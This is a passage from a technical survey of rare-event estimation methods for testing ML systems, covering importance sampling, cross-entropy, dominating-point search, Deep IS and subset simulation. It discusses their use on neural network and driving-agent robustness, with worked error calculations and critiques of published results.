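Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this example in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, with failure above γ or below −kγ for any k between 0 and 3. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially, while the relative variance computed from the sample most likely stays moderate. They call the resulting underestimation dangerous because the usual diagnostics do not detect it.

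The last row of the table shows defensive sampling, a common safeguard that draws a fixed share of the samples from the real distribution. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a missed region can no longer produce a weight of 10¹⁴. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses defensive sampling in tests of language models. But on average, only about one sample in 13 million lands in the missed region below −4.80, so a tester who stops at 540 samples still gets about half the true value.

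### Effective sample size

Even when a proposal reaches every failure region, unequal weights waste samples. Let vᵢ = I(xᵢ)w(xᵢ) be the contribution of sample i to the sum. The effective sample size is

(Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ².

The effective sample size for k failing samples is k if their weights are equal, and about 1 if one weight is much larger than the others. In the example with one failure region, it is about 85 for 540 samples, so the useful fraction is 16%. It is still about 85 when the second region exists and the proposal misses it, because the formula uses only the samples drawn.

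With many inputs, weights easily become very unequal. If the inputs are independent under both distributions, the weight is a product with one factor per input, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per input. Such a sum is often close to normally distributed. If log w has mean m and variance s², the average of w is exp(m + s²/2) and the average of w² is exp(2m + 2s²). The useful fraction is the square of the first divided by the second:

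exp(2m + s²) / exp(2m + 2s²) = exp(−s²).

The useful fraction is 37% for s² = 1, 0.7% for s² = 5, and 0.005% for s² = 10. Each input adds its own term to s², so s² grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

Suppose the system has 999 more standard normal inputs that don't affect failure, so it still fails when the first input is above 4.75. If the proposal keeps the original distributions of these extra inputs, their factors in the weights all equal 1 and 540 samples are still enough. But if the tester estimates the centre of the proposal by averaging 100 failing samples, each coordinate of the centre is off by about 0.1. These errors add 999 × 0.1² ≈ 10 to the variance of the log-weights, and the number of samples needed rises from 540 to about 14 million. With only nine extra inputs, errors of the same size would raise it to about 600.

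The formula should be applied only to samples that fail, because the others contribute nothing to the estimate. In the one-input example, log w has a variance of 22.6 over all samples from the proposal, which would imply a useful fraction of about 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate still works because the largest weights belong to samples that do not fail.

### Centring the proposal on design points

Engineers have centred proposals on the design point since the 1980s. When the boundary is flat, this works with any number of inputs, because the weight depends only on the component of x in the direction of the design point.

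A good proposal is harder to find when the boundary is curved. In the 1,000-input example of the previous section, x₁₀₀₀ typically has to reach about 9 for the system to fail, but a proposal centred on the design point raises its average only to 4, so only about one sample in two million fails. A proposal centred at x₁₀₀₀ = 8.7, where typical failures lie, would work far better, but that value can't be inferred from the design point. *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a general problem: with many inputs, a proposal with a single peak fails to describe the region that matters, and the variance rises dramatically.

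When there are several design points, the tester can use a mixture, which picks one of the points at random and draws from a normal distribution centred there. The mixture in the table needs only 550 samples for both regions, but the tester has to know where the second region is. Papaioannou and colleagues add that good mixtures are hard to estimate when there are many inputs and the limit state function is strongly nonlinear.

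### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method fits the proposal to samples instead of searching for design points. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and looks for the member q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal q*. This divergence is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over samples from q*. For the normal family, the best proposal has the same mean and covariance as the real distribution restricted to failures.

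The tester has no failures to fit at the start, so the method works through a series of easier targets:

1. Draw samples from the current proposal, beginning with the real distribution.
2. Rank them by the limit state function g and keep the 10% closest to failure. If more than 10% already fail, keep all the failures.
3. Fit the family to these samples, using their importance weights.
4. Repeat until step 2 keeps only real failures, then draw a new sample from the final proposal and compute the estimate.

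When failure means a value above 4.75, the standard deviation is fixed at 1 and the samples are large, the proposal's centre moves from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 4.9. The final proposal needs about 540 samples, as before.

A poorly chosen family can make the method inefficient or unreliable. If failure can also occur below −4.80, the closest single normal distribution has its centre at 0.6 and a standard deviation of 4.9. It covers both failure regions but places most of its samples between them, so it needs about 2,500 samples, compared with 550 for the mixture. In practice, the samples kept in an early round may also come mostly from one side, and later proposals then follow that side. Arief and colleagues warn that the method is reliable only if the family is rich enough to cover all the important regions and the fit converges to them.

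*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, a 2025 paper on structural reliability, lists further weaknesses. The method discards most of its samples in every round, normal proposals become numerically unstable with many inputs, and the estimate becomes less stable when there are several failure regions. *Variational autoencoder with weighted samples for high-dimensional non-parametric adaptive importance sampling* (2023) also reports that normal distributions and mixtures of them do very badly with many inputs. It replaces them with a neural network that generates each sample from two random numbers. This allows much more flexible proposals, but the network still learns only from the samples found in earlier rounds.

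### Finding every centre in a small network

For some neural networks, a tester can prove that no failure region is missing. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, do this for piecewise linear models, which include networks with ReLU units. Their search works as follows in standard normal space:

1. Find the failure a₁ closest to the origin, which is the design point.
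2. Draw the plane through a₁ at right angles to the line from the origin, and remove everything beyond it.
3. Find the closest failure among those that remain, and remove everything beyond its plane too.
4. Continue until no failure remains.

The results are known as dominating points, and the proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on them. Every failure lies beyond the plane of at least one centre, and this limits the weights. With r centres, the proposal's density is at least 1/r times that of any one component. For a failure x beyond the plane of centre a, this gives

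w(x) ≤ r × exp(−‖a‖²/2 − a·(x − a)) ≤ r × exp(−β²/2),

because a·(x − a) is not negative beyond the plane and no centre is closer to the origin than β. The enormous weights of the two-region example therefore cannot occur.

Each search has to find the closest failure in the whole space, whereas a gradient search might stop at a local minimum. Bai and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A ReLU unit with input t and output y = max(t, 0) becomes four linear inequalities and one such variable z, which is 1 if the unit is on:

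y ≥ t, y ≥ 0, y ≤ uz, y ≤ t − l(1 − z),

where l and u are lower and upper limits on t. A solver can then find the closest failure or prove that none is left. The bump method for finding several design points offers no such proof.

Bai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed network, M/p² grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises, while p shrinks exponentially. The required number of samples therefore grows far more slowly than with plain Monte Carlo. The theorem doesn't give the number of samples a particular network needs.

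Their test on real data used measurements from a gamma-ray telescope, with ten inputs per event. The network had two hidden layers with 20 neurons and classified 87% of the test events correctly. The researchers added normal noise to one correctly classified event and estimated the probability of a wrong answer. The search found 217 centres for the network and 53 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With 50,000 samples per estimate, the confidence intervals were narrow at every noise level. Intervals can also be narrow when the estimate misses a region, but the search had ruled that out here.

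The number of inequalities grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the time to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. Even in 2020, networks in practical use were far larger than this one.

A tester may not need every centre. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), by the same four researchers, includes a problem that estimates the probability that a random quantity overshoots a level. The estimate was (9.7 ± 0.7) × 10⁻⁸ with four centres and (9.2 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁸ with ten. The extra centres made no clear difference to the estimate and widened its confidence interval. Leaving out a centre does little harm if its region is improbable or if samples from neighbouring centres reach it, but a tester who has not found all the centres cannot easily check either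 condition.

### Upper bounds and Deep IS

Many systems are too large for an exact search, or the tester can only run them and see the result. For such systems, Arief and colleagues proposed Deep-PrAE in 2020. It trains a small ReLU network to predict which inputs cause failure, then runs Bai and colleagues' search on this stand-in network.

The stand-in may wrongly label some failures as safe, and the estimate would then be too low. Deep-PrAE avoids this by assuming that failure is monotone, meaning that raising any coordinate of a failing input cannot make it safe. If a sample is safe, every input in the box between it and the origin must then be safe too. The method adjusts the stand-in until it labels as safe only inputs inside these boxes. The stand-in's failure region then contains every real failure, so the probability of that region is an upper bound on p.

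The assumption makes sense for some physical risks, such as increasing loads on a beam, but it is hard to justify for image noise, where making a pixel brighter may make a classifier error more or less likely.

Deep IS, from 2022, gives up the guarantee in exchange for an estimate closer to the true value. It uses the stand-in only to choose the centres, then runs the real system on the samples. Errors in the stand-in therefore make the proposal less efficient but do not bias the estimator. But they can still leave out a failure region, and the estimate would then be too low without any warning.

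In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues tested both methods on MicronNet, a compact classifier of German traffic signs. They took one correctly classified 32 × 32 pixel image per class and added independent normal noise to every pixel. The stand-in had 72 neurons and 1,024 inputs. The results below are for the lower of two noise levels.

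| Method | Estimate of the error rate | Samples reported for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 18,181,798 |
| Deep IS | 2.04 × 10⁻⁶ | 418,983 |
| Deep-PrAE (upper bound) | 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ | 118,370 |

Deep IS needed 43 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo, and its estimate was within 2% of Monte Carlo's. The upper bound was 14 times too high, which might be enough to show that a classifier is acceptable but not to choose between two good ones. At the higher noise level, with an error rate of 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, Deep IS needed half as many samples as plain Monte Carlo and gave a 9% lower estimate.

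The plain Monte Carlo figure in the table looks too small. At a rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, 18 million samples produce about 36 errors, which gives a relative error of 17%. Reaching 10% takes about 50 million. If the figure for Deep IS is right, its advantage in samples is larger than reported.

Deep IS may not have saved any computing time over plain Monte Carlo. The researchers stopped the search after 72 hours, when it had found 100 of a much larger number of centres. In that time, a computer that classifies 200 images per second could test about 50 million. The method makes more sense when each test is slow, as in a detailed driving simulation. By stopping early, the researchers also lost the proof that no region was missing. They could tell that the estimate was good only by comparing it with the plain Monte Carlo result.

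An extended version, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), adds a driving test. In a nine-second simulation, one car cuts in front of an automated car while another follows close behind. Plain Monte Carlo needed 431,210 simulations to reach a relative error of 20%, and Deep IS needed 178,832, a gain of only a factor of 2.4. For the traffic signs, the gain grew as errors became rarer and reached a factor of 659 at the rarest setting. The researchers calculated the plain Monte Carlo figure for that setting from a formula because running it would have taken too long, so they had no independent check on the estimate there.

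### Placing the proposal with adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack finds a nearby failure much faster than a mixed-integer program because it follows the gradient of the real network and needs no stand-in for it. Tit and Furon compared their attack-guided proposals with cross-entropy importance sampling, FORM and SORM on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and reported accurate estimates for a variety of models. They acknowledged that the method depends on how effective the attack is and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

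The number of samples needed depends heavily on the quality of the attack. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance 5. A proposal centred on the nearest adversarial example needs about 570 samples for a relative error of 10%. If the attack instead stops at a boundary point at distance 5.5, that point is √(5.5² − 5²) = 2.3 to the side of the nearest one. This sideways error multiplies M by exp(2.3²), or about 190, and raises the number of samples to about 127,000. The same shortfall made the FORM estimate in the previous section 15 times too low, but importance sampling still gives the right answer, with far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo needs.

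The same calculation suggests one reason for the trouble with ImageNet. A sideways error of total length 2.1 reduces efficiency to 1% of its original value, however many inputs there are. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is an error of 0.08 standard deviations per pixel. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has about 150,000 colour values, so the same total error is only 0.006 standard deviations per value. Curved boundaries add to the problem. Tit's doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), also stresses that traditional reliability methods are hard to apply to deep learning's complex, high-dimensional data.

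An attack can also miss failure regions. If all attacks on an image end in the same region while another region holds half of the failure probability, the estimate will be half the true value, as in the one-input example.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied systems that act over time, such as a simulated car that must avoid walls. The input is the starting situation, for example the shape of the track. The outcome also depends partly on chance, so the same start can lead to failure on one attempt and not on the next.

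If a test started from x fails with probability h(x), the ideal proposal is proportional to f(x)√h(x). When two starts are equally likely under f but one is 100 times less likely to lead to failure, that start should still get a tenth as many tests as the other. When h can only be 0 or 1, √h equals h, so the formula gives q* again.

The tester does not know h, and a good agent fails too rarely for a network to learn h from that agent's episodes alone. One of Uesato and colleagues' agents, a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, failed about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training. Agents from earlier in training fail much more often, so the researchers used their records to train a network that predicts h from the start and the stage of training.

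To estimate the failure rate, the method draws starts from the real distribution and keeps each with probability √h, where h is the predicted probability of failure from that start. It runs the agent only on the starts it keeps, and counts each failure as 1/√h and each success as zero. The estimate is the average of these values multiplied by the mean of √h over a large number of real starts. The method needs no formula for the distribution of starts, only a quick way to draw from it. The predictor only has to get the relative probabilities of failure right, because the estimate does not change if every prediction is too high by the same factor.

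The researchers also used the predictor simply to look for failures. The table shows the median number of episodes before the first failure across five agents in each setting.

| Setting | Random starts | Starts chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

These figures measure the search for a single failure, which is easier than estimating a failure rate. For the humanoid, the researchers report that importance sampling also reduced the resources needed for a reliable estimate from more than training the agent required to a practical level.

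The approach relies on the final agent failing in ways similar to its predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient otherwise. Suppose the agent acquires a new weakness late in training, and the predictor gives the relevant starts a risk of one in a million. The method keeps only one in 1,000 of these starts, so a short test will probably include none of them and the estimate will leave out the new weakness. Raising the lowest predictions would make the method test such starts more often, but also use more tests on safe ones.

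### Recent work on driving systems

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two learned importance sampling methods to a commercial autonomous trucking system. According to the paper, researchers had previously shown learned importance sampling only on simple academic driving programs. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to disturb the simulation until the vehicle fails, and diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model to produce disturbances that lead to failure. Both found failures where plain Monte Carlo found none. The researchers then grouped the disturbances by their main patterns and traced them to specific flaws in the truck's perception system. The paper lists the demonstration and this diagnosis as its two main contributions, so it shows more progress in finding failures than in measuring how often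 they occur.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator for autonomous systems with an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples, whereas Bai and colleagues' theorem describes a trend as failures become rarer. Any such guarantee needs a limit on the weights that comes from outside the sample, because a sample can show no sign of a problem, as in the two-region example. The same requirement applies to proposals built from language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if such a proposal gives too little probability to some failures, the weights can become extremely large or the estimate can collapse.

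## Subset simulation and its use on classifiers

Subset simulation estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones, each of which takes a modest number of samples to measure. For example, the probability of getting 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, but it is the product of 20 factors of one half. The method needs neither importance weights nor a design point. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck presented it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tried it on an oscillator driven by random noise and a five-storey building in an earthquake.

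Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace the idea to Kahn and Harris, who studied how particles pass through matter in 1951. A simulated particle rarely gets through a thick shield, so a splitting method marks several surfaces inside the shield and turns every particle that reaches one into, say, ten copies, which continue independently. Each copy carries a tenth of its parent's weight, so the total weight that gets through is still correct on average. Cérou and Guyader use "subset simulation" and "adaptive multilevel splitting" as two names for the same method.

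Copies of a particle soon separate because random events continue to affect each one after the split. Copies of a language model's partial answer also separate, because the model samples the remaining tokens at random. A noisy image has no later random steps, so its copies stay identical, and subset simulation needs an extra step to make them different.

### The algorithm

The method surrounds the failure region F with larger regions F₁, F₂, …, F_L, each inside the one before. The failure probability is then

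p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_L),

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability that an input lies in F₂ given that it lies in F₁. Nobody has to choose these regions in advance, because the algorithm sets them as it goes:

1. Draw N samples from the real distribution and compute the limit state function g for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the lowest g, which are the closest to failure. Set the first level g₁ halfway between the last sample kept and the first one dropped. F₁ is the set of all inputs with g below g₁, and its estimated probability is 0.1.
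3. Start a random walk from each kept sample and refuse every step that leaves F₁. Nine steps from each bring the population back to N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new population. Each round adds a level and another factor of 0.1.
5. Stop when at least 10% of the samples are real failures. After L levels, the estimate is 0.1ᴸ times the share of samples that fail.

In the earlier example with one standard normal input and failure above 4.75, the levels are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. About a tenth of the samples above 4.26 are also above 4.75, so the estimated failure probability is about 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

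The random walks need no burn-in period, because the kept samples already follow the real distribution restricted to F₁ and a suitable walk preserves that distribution.

In this algorithm, g is a progress score that measures how close a non-failing sample is to failure. The tester doesn't need to know where the failures are or how many regions they form. Suppose the system also fails below −4.80, as in the earlier two-region example. If g is the distance to the nearer boundary, the first level keeps roughly equal numbers of samples from both sides. Chance then shifts the balance by about 5 percentage points per level when the method keeps 100 samples, or somewhat more if they are correlated, so neither side is likely to lose all its samples within six levels.

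### Moving samples when there are many inputs

Step 3 is the difficult one. The classic random walk for it is the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a candidate x + σz from the current point x, where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the step size. If the candidate is inside the current level, the algorithm accepts it with probability min(1, f(candidate)/f(x)). If the candidate is outside the level or is not accepted, the walk stays at x and counts it again.

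With many inputs, this walk hardly moves. Au and Beck noticed the problem in 2001, according to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011). It happens because nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around the origin, and the walk's steps usually land outside it. With 1,000 inputs, a typical sample x is about 31.6 from the origin. A step with σ = 1 is about the same length and almost at right angles to x, so the candidate ends up about 44.7 from the origin. The density there is lower by a factor of around e⁵⁰⁰, so the walk almost never accepts the candidate.

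Shorter steps don't help enough. With σ = 0.075, the walk accepts about 23% of candidates, but each accepted step is only about 2.4 long, while two independent samples are about 45 apart. The walk needs roughly 1,500 steps to become largely independent of its starting point, but step 3 allows only nine.

Au and Beck's fix is to accept or reject each coordinate's new value separately. The walk proposes a new value for the first coordinate, accepts it with probability min(1, φ(new)/φ(old)), and otherwise keeps the old value. It does the same for every other coordinate, combines the results into one candidate, and runs the model once to check whether the candidate is inside the level. With σ = 1, about 70% of the coordinates change, and the candidate is typically a distance of about 21 from the starting point. The 1,000 decisions take almost no computing time because they don't require running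 the model.

The repair requires independent inputs, which the transformation to standard normal space provides. Large steps often produce candidates outside the level, and small steps produce near-duplicates, so Zuev recommends adjusting the step size at each level so that 30% to 50% of the assembled candidates fall inside that level.

### How many evaluations it takes

For p = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 samples per level, the estimate is a product of six factors of 0.1. The first factor takes 1,000 evaluations of g. The other five take 900 each, because the method reuses 100 samples from the previous level, so the total is 5,500.

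Each factor is an ordinary proportion, so its relative variance follows from the plain Monte Carlo formula:

(1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009.

If all samples were independent, the relative variances would simply add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of 23%.

Samples from the same random walk resemble one another, so they contain less information than independent ones. The usual correction multiplies the relative variance of each later factor by 1 + γ, where γ is the correlation factor:

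γ = 2 × [0.9ρ₁ + 0.8ρ₂ + … + 0.1ρ₉].

Here ρₖ is the correlation between two samples k steps apart in the same walk, with each scored 1 if it reaches the next level and 0 if not. If the samples are independent, γ is 0. If the walks never move, γ is 9, and the 1,000 samples are equivalent to only 100 independent ones. With γ = 2, the total relative variance is 0.009 + 5 × 0.027 = 0.144, and the relative error is 38%. Plain Monte Carlo needs just over six million evaluations for a similar error of 40%, about 1,100 times as many as subset simulation.

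For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10%, subset simulation needs about 14,400 samples per level, or 79,000 evaluations in total, compared with 10⁸ for plain Monte Carlo. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. Lowering the probability to 10⁻¹² doubles the number of levels, and each level then needs about twice as many samples to keep the total error the same. The total number of evaluations therefore rises about fourfold, while for plain Monte Carlo it rises a millionfold.

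The choice of 10% is not critical. Keeping a larger share makes each factor easier to measure but adds levels. For independent samples and a fixed error, the total number of samples needed is proportional to (1 − p₀)/(p₀(ln p₀)²), where p₀ is the share kept. This number is lowest when p₀ is near 0.2 and only about 10% higher at 0.1. Zuev and colleagues likewise conclude that shares between 0.1 and 0.3 work about equally well.

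In the 1,000-input example with the curved boundary, subset simulation would need 18 levels and about 17,200 evaluations. Its relative error would be about 40% with independent samples and 70% with γ = 2, which is large but much smaller than the errors of FORM and SORM.

Real errors can be larger than the formula implies. Zuev tested the method on the sum of 1,000 standard normal inputs, which exceeds the chosen threshold with probability 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each run used 3,000 samples per level and about 30,000 evaluations in total. The average estimate over 100 runs was 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, so there was no clear bias, but the relative error of a single run was 74%. The formula gives 17% for independent samples and 29% for γ = 2. Even if the walks never moved, it would give only just over 50%.

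The step size probably explains much of this. Zuev used σ = 1 throughout, so only about 3% of candidates at the last level would be inside the required region. With nine attempts each, about three quarters of the walks would never leave their starting point. Many samples at one level are therefore copies of a single sample from the level before, and the formula leaves out this dependence between levels. It is safer to estimate the error from the spread of results across repeated full runs. Even with an error of 74%, the method needed about 500,000 times fewer evaluations than plain Monte Carlo would for the same precision.

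### Bias and slow mixing

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof by Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset that adaptive splitting is unbiased if every new sample is an exact draw from the real distribution inside the current level and g has a continuous distribution. Random walks of limited length meet the first condition only approximately.

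Cérou and Guyader prove a weaker result for the version with random walks. As the number of samples grows, the estimate converges to the true probability, and its error becomes as small as it would be with levels placed perfectly in advance. Their theorem requires the probability density of g to be continuous and positive at each level. A yes-or-no g doesn't meet this requirement, and it also provides no way to pick out the 10% of samples closest to failure. Even a gradually changing g can lead the samples away from the real failures, and the engineer Karl Breitung has constructed examples where this happens.

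A walk mixes slowly if it takes many steps before its position no longer depends on where it started. In the extreme case, the walks never move. The population then ends up as copies of the best original sample, and no later level can get beyond it. The running estimate keeps falling and the algorithm never finds a failure, even though failures exist. In less extreme cases, most of the population may descend from a few early samples, and the result will miss any failure region that none of them were near.

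Webb and colleagues guard against this with much longer walks. They usually take up to 1,000 steps from each sample at each level and keep only the last point. On problems they could check with plain Monte Carlo, the number of steps made little difference when they kept 10% of the samples per level. When they kept 25% or 50%, it mattered a great deal, and the estimates were more biased. One likely reason is that keeping half the samples takes more than three times as many levels as keeping 10%, and imperfect mixing adds some error at each level.

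The long walks cancel much of the reduction in network runs. With 10,000 samples per level and 1,000 steps per sample, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 50 million runs. Assuming the walks mix well, that is around a quarter of what plain Monte Carlo would need for the same precision. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ takes only about 90 million runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need about 10¹².

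### Splitting on neural networks

Webb and colleagues first tested their method on a small network that takes six inputs and decides whether two cars on given paths will collide. Researchers in formal verification had written 500 properties for the network, each requiring a certain output for all inputs within certain limits. An exact search had established that 172 of the properties can be violated and 328 cannot, so the right answers were known.

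They drew inputs uniformly within the limits and estimated each property's probability of violation. Both methods gave zero for all 328 properties that always hold. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples found no violations for 8 of the 172 properties that can be violated, while splitting found violations for all 172. Those 8 properties each have a violation probability below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, by the rule from the first section. The two methods agreed closely where violations were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure.

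In the other tests, the researchers changed every pixel of an image by a random amount up to a limit ε and estimated the probability that this would change the network's prediction. The table compares the methods and gives the time each takes per estimate.

| Network | Input values | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 6 | 10¹⁰ samples, 3 minutes | 10,000 samples per level, 3 seconds |
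| MNIST and CIFAR-10, two hidden layers of 256 units | 784 and 3,072 | 5 × 10⁹ samples, 20 minutes | 10,000 samples per level, a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet with about 2 million parameters | 3,072 | 5 × 10⁶ samples, about an hour | 300 samples per level, 5 to 15 minutes |

The methods again agreed wherever ε was large enough for plain Monte Carlo to find errors. For smaller ε, there was no independent check, and the only evidence for the estimates was that they formed a smooth curve and stabilized as the walks got longer.

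On MNIST, 250 steps per sample gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed longer walks. This fits the behaviour of the original Metropolis algorithm, since Webb and colleagues also moved all pixels together instead of deciding on each pixel's move separately. They suggested replacing their walk with a more efficient one.

The error bars were barely visible in all these experiments, but the results are on a logarithmic scale. The method keeps only 30 of its 300 samples at each level. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the relative error of one run would be about 55% even with perfect mixing. One run could therefore distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻⁸ but not from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

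All of these estimates also concern noise around one image at a time. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) extends the idea to a risk measure for the whole classifier, which uses a distribution of random corruptions around each image instead of the worst possible change.

### When the true probability may be zero

Structural engineers can assume that a building could fail under some load, but a network may have no failures within the permitted noise. Ordinary splitting would then never stop, because its levels would keep approaching the lowest possible value of g without reaching zero.

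Webb and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability, P_min. The running estimate falls with every level, so once it drops below P_min, the final estimate would also be below it. The algorithm then stops and returns zero. In one experiment they set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes about 109 levels to reach. A result of zero means only that this run's estimate would have been below P_min. The true probability could be higher if the walks mixed badly.

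Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn the stopping rule into a hypothesis test with a known error rate. The user chooses a critical probability p_c, and the test certifies the network for an image if the failure probability appears to be below p_c. Their algorithm, the "Last Particle" simulation, removes one sample at a time:

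1. Draw N samples from the noise distribution.
2. Find the sample furthest from failure and make its g the new level.
3. Replace it with a copy of one of the others, and move the copy by a random walk of t steps inside the level.
4. Repeat. If all N samples fail, stop and refuse the certificate. If that has not happened after m rounds, certify the network.

If every replacement is an independent draw, each round lowers the natural logarithm of the region's probability by a random amount with mean 1/N. The number of rounds before the level reaches failure therefore follows a Poisson distribution, shifted by one, and varies around N ln(1/p), which is about 46 for N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹⁰. With m = 64, a network whose failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or more has at most a 1% chance of being certified.

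At 50 steps per round, the test takes at most about 3,200 runs of the network. Plain Monte Carlo would need 4.6 × 10¹⁰ trials without a failure to support the same conclusion. Tit and colleagues report using about four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from using two samples instead of thousands. Two samples can be enough for a yes-or-no decision, but they give a poor estimate. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, a typical estimate would be off by a factor of about 30.

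The 1% limit also depends on the replacements being independent. Tit and colleagues prove that the error from imperfect replacements shrinks exponentially as the number of steps t grows, but they don't prove that 20 or 40 steps are enough for a real network. Their walk proposes (x + sz)/√(1 + s²), where s sets the step size. This proposal leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged for any number of inputs, so it avoids the problem with the original Metropolis step. It doesn't help samples cross between separate failure regions, and two samples can't cover many regions at once.

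### Certificates that turned out to be wrong

Tit and colleagues compared their test with ERAN, a set of formal verification tools, on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They tested five properties on each of the system's 45 networks, for a total of 225 cases. They set p_c to 10⁻⁵⁰, N to 2 and t to 40.

| | ERAN proves the property | ERAN rejects it | ERAN gives no answer |
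|---|---|---|---|
| Test certifies | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Test refuses | 0 | 103 | 4 |

The test gave a certificate in every case that ERAN proved, but also in 9 of the 112 that ERAN rejected. Tit and colleagues say this happened because p_c was not low enough, which would mean that the failures in these cases have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

This explanation is hard to accept for networks with only five inputs. A box-shaped failure region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would span only 10⁻¹⁰ of the permitted range of each input, far less than the spacing of ordinary single-precision numbers. The random walks may instead have got stuck in places where g was low but still positive. Or the failures may have no volume, for example because they lie exactly on the edge of the permitted range. Ten repeated runs gave identical decisions, so repetition would not have exposed the errors.

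On MNIST, with p_c set to 10⁻³⁵, the researchers compared the test with DeepPoly, a faster verifier that proves some properties and leaves others undecided.

| Largest change per pixel | Images DeepPoly certifies | Images the test certifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

DeepPoly certifies an image only if no permitted change can alter the prediction, and the statistical test rejects an image only after finding changes that do. The share of completely robust images must therefore lie between the share DeepPoly certifies and the share the test accepts. At a limit of 0.1, this range is 22% to 85%.

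The test also ran on ImageNet photographs, with p_c at 10⁻¹⁵ and walks of only 20 steps. It averaged between 1,037 and 1,537 network runs per image. At the smallest noise limit, 0.02, it certified 71 of 100 images for MobileNet and 81 for the larger ResNet50. No formal verifier or plain Monte Carlo run checked these certificates.

### A small probability and a proof

A formal verifier searches for a proof that no input in a given set makes the network fail, while splitting estimates the share of that set that fails. When splitting finds a failure, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input, so the two methods agree. The estimate also shows how common failures are, whereas a verifier returns the same verdict whether one permitted input in ten fails or one in 10²⁰.

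When splitting finds no failure, this does not prove that none exists. Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel images fails only if every pixel is in the top tenth of its permitted range. Under uniform noise, the probability of this is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴. Splitting with a P_min of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ would return zero, but a verifier could not prove the classifier safe, because failures exist. The difference has no practical importance for random noise, since nobody will ever see such an image by chance, but someone who can set the pixels deliberately could produce one. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the failure probability when there is an effective adversary.

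Proofs take a lot of computation, however. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method runs in a manageable time on all large networks. Faster verifiers such as DeepPoly avoid this by checking a simpler set that contains all possible outputs. If every point in that set is safe, the network is safe. Otherwise, the result doesn't show whether the problem lies in the network or in the approximation.

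Webb and colleagues saw both limits in an experiment on robust training. They trained a small MNIST network with a method that also produces certificates, and estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images during training. The training targeted changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Splitting showed that most images were already robust to changes of this size at the start. Robustness to changes of 0.2 improved with training, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The researchers could not have detected this decline with certificates, because computing them for 0.2 or 0.3 took more memory than their hardware had.

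### Better walks and learned progress scores

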